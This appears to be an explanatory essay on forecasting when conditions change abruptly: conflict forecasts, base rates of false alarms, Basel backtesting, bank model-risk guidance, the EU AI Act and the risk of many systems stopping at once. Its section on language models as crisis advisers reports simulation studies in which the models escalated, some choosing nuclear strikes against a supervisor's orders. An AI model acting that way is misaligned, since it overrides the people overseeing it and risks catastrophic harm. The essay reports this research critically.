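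*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest VIEWS competition, in which teams from 13 institutions forecast the number of deaths in each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams had to submit by the end of June 2024, before the outcomes could be known (*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, 2024). Each forecast was a probability distribution, because a planner who expects ten deaths next month also needs to know about a small chance of 1,000.

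PRIO reported that in February 2025, partway through the period, a benchmark called Conflictology led at both country and local level. For a country, it treats the death counts of the previous 12 months as the range of what could happen next. An observed Markov model, which estimates how likely a country is to move between states such as peace and war, was close behind.

A forecast based on the last 12 months does well because most of the world changes little from one year to the next. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries, or 40%, with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025, including 57,166 deaths in Ukraine alone. But Conflictology, the leader of the competition, assigns zero probability to a new war in a country that had no conflict deaths in the last 12 months.

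*The geometry of conflict* (2026) estimates how much such methods miss. Its model forecasts deaths only in zones that had some in the previous year. About 10% of later deaths occurred in the zones it excluded. The paper adds that a model trained to minimize its overall error is unlikely to predict onsets, because they are so rare that trying to predict them usually doesn't reduce that error.

The CRPS shows how small the reward is. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of a war with 1,000 deaths. A forecaster who says there will certainly be no deaths has an expected score of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. One who correctly gives a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected score of

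$$0.99 \times (0.01^2 \times 1{,}000) + 0.01 \times (0.99^2 \times 1{,}000) = 9.9.$$

Knowing the true risk improves the score by only 1%, so a slightly better forecast for Ukraine could easily outweigh it. *The geometry of conflict* suggests scoring forecasts of onsets separately and rewarding correct ones heavily. This would at least show which systems can predict any onsets.

VIEWS correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. This record should also be compared with a baseline, because repeating the previous year's list might do as well. The list for 2026 did not include Iran, and it ranked Burkina Faso tenth with a forecast of 1,200 deaths. War broke out in Iran in late February, and ACLED's *Raleigh Report April 2026* (2026) counted 1,347 deaths there in the first 32 days. ACLED and VIEWS count deaths differently, but Iran probably had more deaths in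 about a month than VIEWS forecast for Burkina Faso for the whole year.

ACLED's human analysts did better. On 27 February, ACLED's *Q&A* (2026) described Iran as on the edge of war and pointed to the American military build-up. The war began within days. The warning came too late for most preparations, and one success doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong.

### What CAST forecast before and after 7 October 2023

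Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed at least 1,195 people, by CTC Sentinel (2024)'s count. Israel responded by bombing Gaza. ACLED (2023) compared that month's violence with CAST's forecast, and ACLED (2023) did the same for November:

| Month | Events forecast worldwide | Events recorded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10,809 | 13,392 | +24% |
| November 2023 | 12,096 | 12,224 | +1% |

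CAST didn't predict the war. Its largest errors in October included underestimates for Israel, Palestine, Lebanon and Syria. In November its global total was almost exactly right, but partly because errors cancelled out. Its forecasts of violence were still too low for Palestine and Lebanon, and were now too high for Israel. These errors would fit a model that had adjusted to the war in the region but projected that the fighting would stay where it had been in October.

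CAST adapted about as fast to the war in Sudan, which began on 15 April 2023. Violence roughly tripled compared with the five weeks before, according to ACLED's *Sudan Situation Update* (2023). Attacks on civilians had made up over 80% of events before the war, but battles made up 77% in April and May. For June, CAST forecast 266 events, 75% of them battles, after 281 events in May. ACLED's *Conflict Early Warning Report* (2023) also shows a drawback of adapting quickly. CAST gave too much weight to a rebound in violence in Syria after an earthquake, and May's total there was about 15% below its forecast.

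A conflict model can catch up in a month or two after a conflict starts. The inflation models of 2021 took much longer, but catching up is much less useful for conflict than for inflation. Economists may need a year to be sure that a break has happened, so a model that detects it sooner is valuable even after the fact. Everyone knows within hours that a war has started, so governments and aid agencies need the warning beforehand.

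Scenarios can also underestimate a conflict's effects. In Sudan, more people fled their homes than the worst-case scenario projected, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Displacement in Sudan worse than the worst case scenario*.

### Why most alarms about new wars are false

Suppose that 1% of peaceful countries go to war in a given year. A detector catches 80% of these onsets and wrongly flags 5% of the quiet cases. Among 1,000 country-years there are 10 onsets and 990 quiet cases, so the detector gives 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The share of correct alarms is

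$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.01}{0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 14\%.$$

The answer depends heavily on how common the event is:

| Chance of the event in each period | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.08% (the same risk, checked monthly) | 1.3% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% |

A detector that works well for escalation in existing wars, which might happen in one period out of five, can therefore be nearly useless for new wars. Running it monthly makes this worse unless the false-alarm rate also falls. The base rate also changes over time. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports a record number of conflicts in 2025 and about 244,600 deaths, the most since 1994. If new wars have also become more common, an alarm is more likely to be correct than it used to be.

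An alarm that is right 14% of the time is still informative, because it raises the estimated risk fourteenfold. Whether the system should then hand over to people depends on what they do next. With 200 countries to watch, the yearly detector gives 11 or 12 alarms a year, which analysts can easily examine. Suppose they confirm 80% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones. Confirmed warnings are then right 39% of the time, although the two steps together catch only 64% of onsets. This assumes the analysts have evidence of their own. If they rely on the same news reports as the model, they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

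Acting on the alarm directly is harder to justify. It is worthwhile only if the action's downsides amount to less than about 14% of the harm it would prevent if the alarm were correct. Sending a diplomat or checking food stocks might meet this threshold, but a mobilization probably wouldn't, and it could provoke the war it was meant to prepare for.

False alarms also wear down the people who receive them. Even when the detector works as designed, there is a 22% chance that the first ten alarms are all false. Nobody can quickly confirm that it is working as designed, because there are only two onsets a year worldwide. After ten years there would be about 20 cases, and an estimated catch rate of 80% would still have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

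Handing over also fails if the people in charge have already made up their minds. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that Israeli intelligence had information that Hamas was preparing an attack, but that senior officials ignored their analysts' warnings. CTC Sentinel's review finds several accumulated problems among both politicians and intelligence services, rather than one glaring failure. A rule for handovers should therefore require the recipient to record a decision and the reason for it, so that dismissing a warning takes at least some thought.

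### Language models as forecasters of escalation

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two language models whether deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level, and compared their forecasts with those of two simple methods. The persistence rule predicts escalation if deaths in the last two weeks were already more than 30% higher than in the two weeks before. The regression uses 11 facts about recent violence but not the country's identity. The totals below are derived from the paper's results for 660 cases, 132 of which were real escalations.

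| Forecaster | Escalations caught | Alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting escalation | 132 | 660 | 20% |
| Persistence rule | 43 | 149 | 29% |
| Regression | 78 | 256 | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 110 | 456 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 68 | about 275 | 25% |

The language models' alarms were hardly better than chance. Nemkova argues that the models sorted countries into types instead of forecasting. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news per violent event, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations that occurred there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The regression caught all five but also raised 17 false alarms.

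The test put the language models at a disadvantage, however. They received only a country's name and a date, so they couldn't know the recent level that deaths had to exceed. Sorting countries by type may be about the best one can do with that information. In a second test, the models also saw the number of violent events in each of the previous three months. Their overall results got worse, but the regression still had more detailed data, including deaths. Testing two older models, both from 2024, with one kind of extra evidence is not enough to support Nemkova's conclusion that extra evidence can't fix the problem.

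### Language models as crisis advisers

Research on advice comes almost entirely from simulations in which a model plays a national leader or military adviser. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes two of these studies. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five models and found that all of them escalated to a statistically significant degree. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning didn't prevent it.

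Later models show the same pattern. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes simulations by Payne in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash all readily crossed the nuclear threshold. It also cites Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' answers.

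A model that treats a simulation as a game, with no lives at stake, may advise a real minister differently, so these studies are weak evidence of how often a deployed adviser would recommend force. The models' sensitivity to the scenario is a more immediate concern. At the start of a crisis the facts are uncertain and change by the hour, so an official could describe the same situation in two reasonable ways and get different advice. Asking the question several times with different versions of the disputed facts would show whether the advice depends on them.

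### How intelligence agencies state their confidence

Intelligence agencies have long had to give advice without reliable statistics, and their rules would suit an AI adviser too. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), links words to probabilities. For example, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, and analysts must not state it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Research by the National Intelligence University found that combining the two confused senior readers.

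The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. The last factor is close to a warning about regime change, because a judgement based on excellent information may still be out of date a week later.

The American standards also tell analysts to name indicators that would alter a judgement, to explain how it differs from the previous one, and to consider whether an opponent is deceiving them. A warning based on the 14% alarm might read:

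- War within a year is very unlikely, at about 14%, but the estimate was 1% last month.
- Confidence in this estimate is low, because two of the five sources in the border region have stopped reporting.
- Field hospitals near the border would raise the estimate, and sending reservists home would lower it.

The first line shows why the change matters, since the risk has risen fourteenfold but still gets a reassuring label on either country's scale. A reader who saw only "very unlikely" might look no further.

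### A test of year-ahead outlooks

Commercial forecasters of political risk rarely follow such rules. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks published over ten years by 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and the IMF. Only 16% of the outlooks named the event that later moved markets, and three explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. A second researcher scored every outlook independently.

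Mouynes runs a geopolitical advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in showing that rival products are poor. The 16% is hard to interpret without a baseline. An outlook that lists 30 risks is more likely to name the right event than one that lists three, but it isn't more useful. Someone also had to decide afterwards which event had moved markets.

Her main complaint, which doesn't depend on the exact figure, is that the outlooks typically give no probabilities or deadlines, so nobody can score them properly. She applies the same standard to Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous for predicting the war between the United States and Iran. Jiang has made hundreds of predictions, most of them wrong or still unresolved.

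### What carries over from economics and epidemiology

Once a war has begun, many of the earlier methods work. Forecasters can shorten the model's memory, widen its intervals after a miss, and compare it with a baseline such as Conflictology. They can also stop publishing its forecasts. DevLab@Penn, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, did this for Ukraine because the Russian invasion had damaged the data and broken the patterns its models relied on (*Semi-Weekly MLP Data Update*, 2024). For other countries, the group highlights only forecasts from models that exceed an accuracy threshold.

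When using these methods in a war, a forecaster should track the number of active sources as well as the number of events, because missing reports don't mean that nothing happened. If half the sources in a province have stopped reporting, 20 recorded events may mean 40 real ones, and a model that treats 20 as the true count will show the fighting dying down.

Monitoring forecast errors gives almost no warning of a war. While a country is at peace, every forecast of zero deaths is correct, so a CUSUM has no errors to add up until the war begins. Coverage doesn't help either, because in a country with one violent year in a hundred, an interval from zero to zero has 99% coverage. Forecasters have to watch the causes of war instead, such as troop movements, threats and failed negotiations, and accept many false alarms.

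The decision to defer to an analyst should also depend on what information the analyst has. The usual rule compares the system's expected error with the person's, but neither has a long enough record on new wars for that comparison. An analyst may see intercepted messages or satellite images that the model never receives, and can ask for more. If the analyst has only the public news, there is little reason to expect a better forecast than the model's.

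Conflict warning allows less openness than epidemiology does. A health agency can publish its indicators and recent errors without changing the virus, but a security agency that publishes the signs it watches for shows opponents what to hide. It may have to share those signs with only a few readers and publish only its overall record. Even that record is ambiguous, because a warning that leads to successful diplomacy looks like a false alarm afterwards.

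## Rules for restricting or stopping a model, and the risk of many stopping at once

An alarm achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it. In 1996, bank supervisors addressed this problem for forecasts of a bank's possible trading losses by tying the number of forecast errors to a penalty.

### The Basel traffic light

Banks estimate these losses with value-at-risk models. If a bank's 99% daily value-at-risk is £10 million, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors let some banks use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold against trading losses, which gives the banks a reason to prefer models with low estimates. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a check on such models. (The committee, which sets international banking standards, now spells its name Basel.)

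Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions, which are the days among the last 250 when it lost more than the 99% limit. A correct model produces 2.5 on average. With up to four exceptions, the bank is in the green zone, and nothing happens. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, and its required capital normally rises. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the supervisor raises the requirement by a third and tells the bank to start improving its model immediately.

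Required capital is a multiple of the model's risk estimate. The multiplier starts at 3, rises to 3.4 at five exceptions and 3.85 at nine, and reaches 4 in the red zone. The Committee chose these steps to bring capital back to roughly what a 99% limit would require. Five exceptions in 250 days mean the model's limit covered losses on only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, a 99% limit is about 14% higher than a 98% limit, so the multiplier rises by 14%, from 3 to about 3.4. In the newer version, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2 and the middle zone is amber, but the zone boundaries are the same.

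The Committee's figures imply these chances of ending up in each zone, assuming that exceptions are independent:

| Share of days the limit really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A red result is strong evidence of a fault, because a correct model almost never produces one. A green result is much weaker evidence that a model is sound, since a model with twice as many exceptions as it should have still has a 44% chance of being rated green. No single cut-off would pass the correct models and fail the bad ones, so the Committee created the yellow zone, where the bank has to show that its model is sound or accept the higher multiplier.

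The count reacts slowly, like other monitors that record only hits and misses. Suppose market volatility doubles overnight and the bank's model doesn't adjust. A limit set at 2.33 standard deviations is now at only 1.16, so losses exceed it on 12% of days. Starting from zero exceptions, the bank reaches the yellow zone after about 41 trading days and the red zone after about 82, or four months. Each exception stays in the count for 250 days, so the penalty can last for most of a year after the turbulence ends.

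The Committee foresaw that a "major regime shift" could produce ten exceptions in a short time. Since they would all have the same cause, a supervisor might waive the penalty and require the bank to update its model as quickly as possible. But the Committee wanted supervisors to do this only "under the most extraordinary circumstances".

### Exceptions in 2007–08 and 2020

The first severe test came in the summer of 2007, when trouble in the American mortgage market spread to other markets. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report on the trade website Risk.net, gives five banks' exceptions for the third quarter. The last column assumes 63 trading days.

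| Bank | Limit | Exceptions | Expected from a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

UBS had reported no exceptions since 1998, then had enough in one quarter to reach the red zone. Lehman had exactly as many as a correct model should produce, and went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, also on Risk.net, concludes that exceptions can't be used to predict a bank's failure. Exceptions measure one-day trading losses, but Lehman collapsed when it could no longer borrow, so a rule for one model doesn't serve as a check on the institution that uses it.

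Large US banks had the same problem as UBS. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that the banks' limits were too cautious before and after the crisis, but that during it losses exceeded them too often and in clusters. Limits that are too cautious in calm years delay the warning, because volatility has to rise further before losses exceed them.

Regime change only partly explains the poor performance of the banks' models. An earlier version of the study, O'Brien and Szerszen's *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), compared them with GARCH models, which update their volatility estimate after each day's result. During the crisis, the GARCH models had fewer exceptions than the banks' models, and those exceptions did not cluster. A bank could therefore have adapted much faster by using a method that economists had known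 since the 1980s.

In March 2020 the pandemic set off exceptions at many banks within weeks. Supervisors softened the consequences in several ways:

- In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the higher multiplier by reducing a separate capital charge, for risks that value-at-risk models leave out.
- In April, the European Central Bank lowered the part of the multiplier that reflects the quality of a bank's risk management, to compensate for the part that exceptions had raised.
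- In June, the European Union changed its law so that supervisors could disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that didn't result from faults in the model.

An example shows the reason for this relief. A bank with a risk estimate of £100 million needs £300 million of capital under the 1996 rule. If the estimate doubles in a crisis, the bank needs £600 million, and the red zone increases that to £800 million. The bank can raise new capital or sell risky positions. One bank can do either with little effect on others, but if many banks sell the same assets in the same week, prices fall and cause further losses.

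Banks that expect relief also have less reason to choose a model that adapts quickly. The Committee's 1996 suggestion seems better than a plain waiver, because the bank escapes the penalty but has to update its model. Supervisors will probably face this choice again. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that exceptions rose when volatile markets returned in late 2021.

### American guidance for other bank models

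Banks also use models to forecast loan losses, set prices and detect fraud, and no traffic-light system covers these models. From 2011 the main American guidance was SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve, and the agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

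The new guidance describes good monitoring in general terms. A bank compares a model's output with actual outcomes, and if errors persist beyond thresholds it has set, it considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The guidance mentions limits on a model's use only as an example of what a bank can do when it has to use a model before validating it. The agencies mention procedures for responding to problems, but don't say when to stop a failing model or who may do so.

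The older letter, SR 11-7, was more useful on human corrections. It treated overrides, where people ignore or change a model's output, as a sign of a possible fault. It said that a model probably needed rebuilding if overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results. This rule would help expose adjustments that hide a break. SR 26-2 doesn't discuss overrides. It only lists overlays, which are adjustments added to a model's output, as one possible response to a model that no longer performs as expected.

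The agencies' definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a bank replaces a failing model with such a rule, the guidance may no longer cover the decision just when it needs the most scrutiny.

SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies write that they won't criticise a bank for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself, because both are new and changing quickly. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI. On 9 July, almost three months later, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management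 Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners. Following a presidential order, OCC (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for what the agency previously called AI. The framework suggests judging a system by the harm it could do instead of by its sophistication. For instance, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a plain growth-rate formula that orders vaccines automatically needs tighter control than a language model that summarises the news for an epidemiologist.

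According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, for the more consequential uses a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system, continue the work by other means and recover. Under the framework, people who monitor a system should have the authority and the practical ability to intervene. For example, an employee with authority to stop a system can't prevent much if they see its decisions only in a weekly report.

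This framework isn't binding either, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its influence will depend on what examiners ask. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators have already asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

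### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules, but they apply to few forecasts in economics, epidemiology or security. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a "high-risk" system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, which a provider can achieve partly through backup or fail-safe plans.

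The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scores for individuals, the pricing of life and health insurance, some police risk assessments, and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. A central bank's inflation forecast, a national epidemic forecast and a bank's value-at-risk model aren't on it. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which include most of the systems governments use to warn of conflict.

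The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest.

Article 26 comes closest to a stopping rule. An organization that uses a high-risk system must suspend it, and inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the Basel rule, this one has no numerical threshold and depends on danger to people, not lost accuracy. A credit model that misjudges borrowers after a recession could stay in use until someone decides that its errors amount to such a danger.

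### When similar systems stop together

All these rules deal with one institution at a time. Stopping a model can protect one institution but harm others if many stop at once. Simultaneous stops are most likely during a regime change, because it causes similar models to fail at the same time.

Suppose ten funds hold the same shares, and each limits its losses by selling everything once the price has fallen by a set amount. The first fund sells at a 3% fall, the next at 4%, and so on up to 12%. If each sale pushes the price down by another 0.5 percentage points, a 3% fall makes the first fund sell, which brings the total fall to 3.5%, and no other fund sells. If each sale pushes the price down by 1.5 points, the first sale brings the fall to 4.5%, which triggers the second fund, and its sale brings the fall to 6%. All ten funds end up selling, and the price falls by 18%. Each fund follows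 the same sensible rule in both cases, but the outcome depends on how large the funds are relative to the market, which none of them can work out from its own records.

Something like this happened in August 2007 to funds that traded shares by computer model. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, couldn't see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys recent losers and sells recent winners. Without borrowed money, it lost almost 7% over three days, from 7 to 9 August, and regained almost 6% on the fourth. Many real funds had borrowed to invest, which multiplied their gains and losses. Khandani and Lo think a large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere, and that this hurt funds with similar holdings, which then reduced their own positions. The evidence is indirect,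 but the rapid rebound suggests that forced selling, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. A fund following the simulated strategy without borrowing would have locked in the loss of almost 7% if it had stopped on the third evening, but would have lost only about 1% if it had been able to hold on for another day.

Automated systems can do harm by stopping at the same time, even if they don't sell. On 6 May 2010 US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that many automated trading systems had paused when prices moved beyond their limits. Each pause was reasonable, because the firms needed to check whether their data were wrong and how much risk they had taken on. But those firms normally did much of the market's buying and selling, and without them some shares briefly traded for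 a cent.

More capable AI might make such episodes faster. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *AI financial crises*, argue that systems trained on similar data will reach the same decision to sell or stay, and that crises which once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make markets move together more closely.

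Some evidence points the other way. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, replaced the people in well-known herding experiments with language models. The models relied more on their own information than people do and followed the crowd less, though instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. This is reassuring about imitation, but each trader in these experiments receives its own private signal, so they don't test what happens when models all read the same news. Ten copies of one model can then all sell at once without imitating one another.

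Forecasts outside finance don't move market prices directly, but stopping many at once can still overload the experts and suppliers their users rely on. If 50 hospitals lose the same admissions forecast in the same week, they may all call the same few epidemiologists and order supplies for the worst case. If each hospital doubles its usual order of oxygen equipment, the supplier faces twice the normal demand during a wave, and the hospitals that order last may get none, even if they have the most patients.

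### Halting everyone at once

Exchanges handle simultaneous withdrawal by stopping all trading at once. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, US share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. Nobody has to trade in a market that others have left, and traders know in advance when it will reopen.

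The crash of May 2010 shows the difference between a common pause and separate withdrawals. An automatic mechanism paused trading in the main share index future for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover. Individual shares had no such pause, and separate withdrawals from trading in them produced the absurd prices. Regulators introduced halts for single shares within weeks.

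A halt that applies to everyone can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The two thresholds were so close that investors had good reason to sell before the second one stopped them from selling. The rule ended trading early on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended it. The falls might have happened anyway, but the episode suggests that a threshold everyone knows about can lead people to rush to act before it is reached.

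An automated adviser can also pause trading by itself. According to press reports, the American firm Betterment held back its customers' trades for more than two hours on the morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016. A two-hour delay rarely matters to someone saving for retirement. It matters more to a customer who needs cash that day, and it would matter to the whole market if the largest advisers paused together. A firm that reserves the right to pause should therefore tell its customers beforehand when it might do so and how they can still get to their money.

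### Thresholds, authority, fallbacks and restarts

A threshold fixed beforehand makes it harder to explain away bad results. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub chose its informal rule only after looking at its failures, so for months nobody was obliged to act. But chance errors can also cross a fixed threshold, and if many organizations share the same one, they will stop together. The Basel Committee combines fixed thresholds with judgment, which is a good approach for other forecasts too. A moderate number of errors leads to a mild restriction unless someone justifies an exception, and the penalty is automatic only when there are more errors than chance would almost ever produce. For an epidemic forecast, the mild restriction could be a shorter horizon or a ban on using the forecast to place orders automatically.

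The authority to restrict a model should not lie only with the people who built it or profit from it. SR 26-2 recommends that a model's critics have enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. It also makes sense to let one person on duty restrict a model at any hour but to require a second person's agreement before it returns, because a needless pause of a few hours usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. This isn't true of systems that others depend on minute by minute, such as a forecast used to balance an electricity grid, so there the person on duty should switch to the fallback instead of just turning the model off.

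Authority to stop a model is of little use without a fallback. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, points out that a kill switch has no practical effect if managers won't disable a failing system because essential work would stop. Under the newer Basel standard, banks always calculate their capital with a standard formula, even for trading desks that use a model. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% limit within a year, it must switch to the formula's figure, which is already available. A health agency could likewise run its baseline forecast every week and have planners use it for one real decision each season, so that they discover any problems before an emergency.

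The fallback should also depend on different things than the model does. Two language models from different companies may have learned from much the same text, and a simple formula that uses the same hospital reports as the model will fail along with it if those reports stop.

A stopped model should have to pass a separate test before it is restarted. Under the traffic light system, a penalty ends once old exceptions drop out of the 250-day count, whether or not the bank has repaired anything. A better condition is a trial in which the repaired model makes forecasts that nobody uses. The table shows how often a model with a 99% limit would pass a trial of 60 trading days.

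| Exceptions allowed in the trial | Correct model passes | Model that covers only 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 5% |
| One | 88% | 19% |

Allowing no exceptions in 60 results keeps out nearly all the bad models but also almost half the good ones. If one exception is allowed, most good models return after three months, along with one in five of the bad ones. Weekly forecasts would take over a year to produce 60 results, so an agency may have to bring the model back sooner and in stages, starting with short horizons or with decisions that are easy to reverse. If a supervisor has restricted many institutions' models for the same reason, it could also stagger their return so that only a few would have to stop again if the repair turned out to be wrong.
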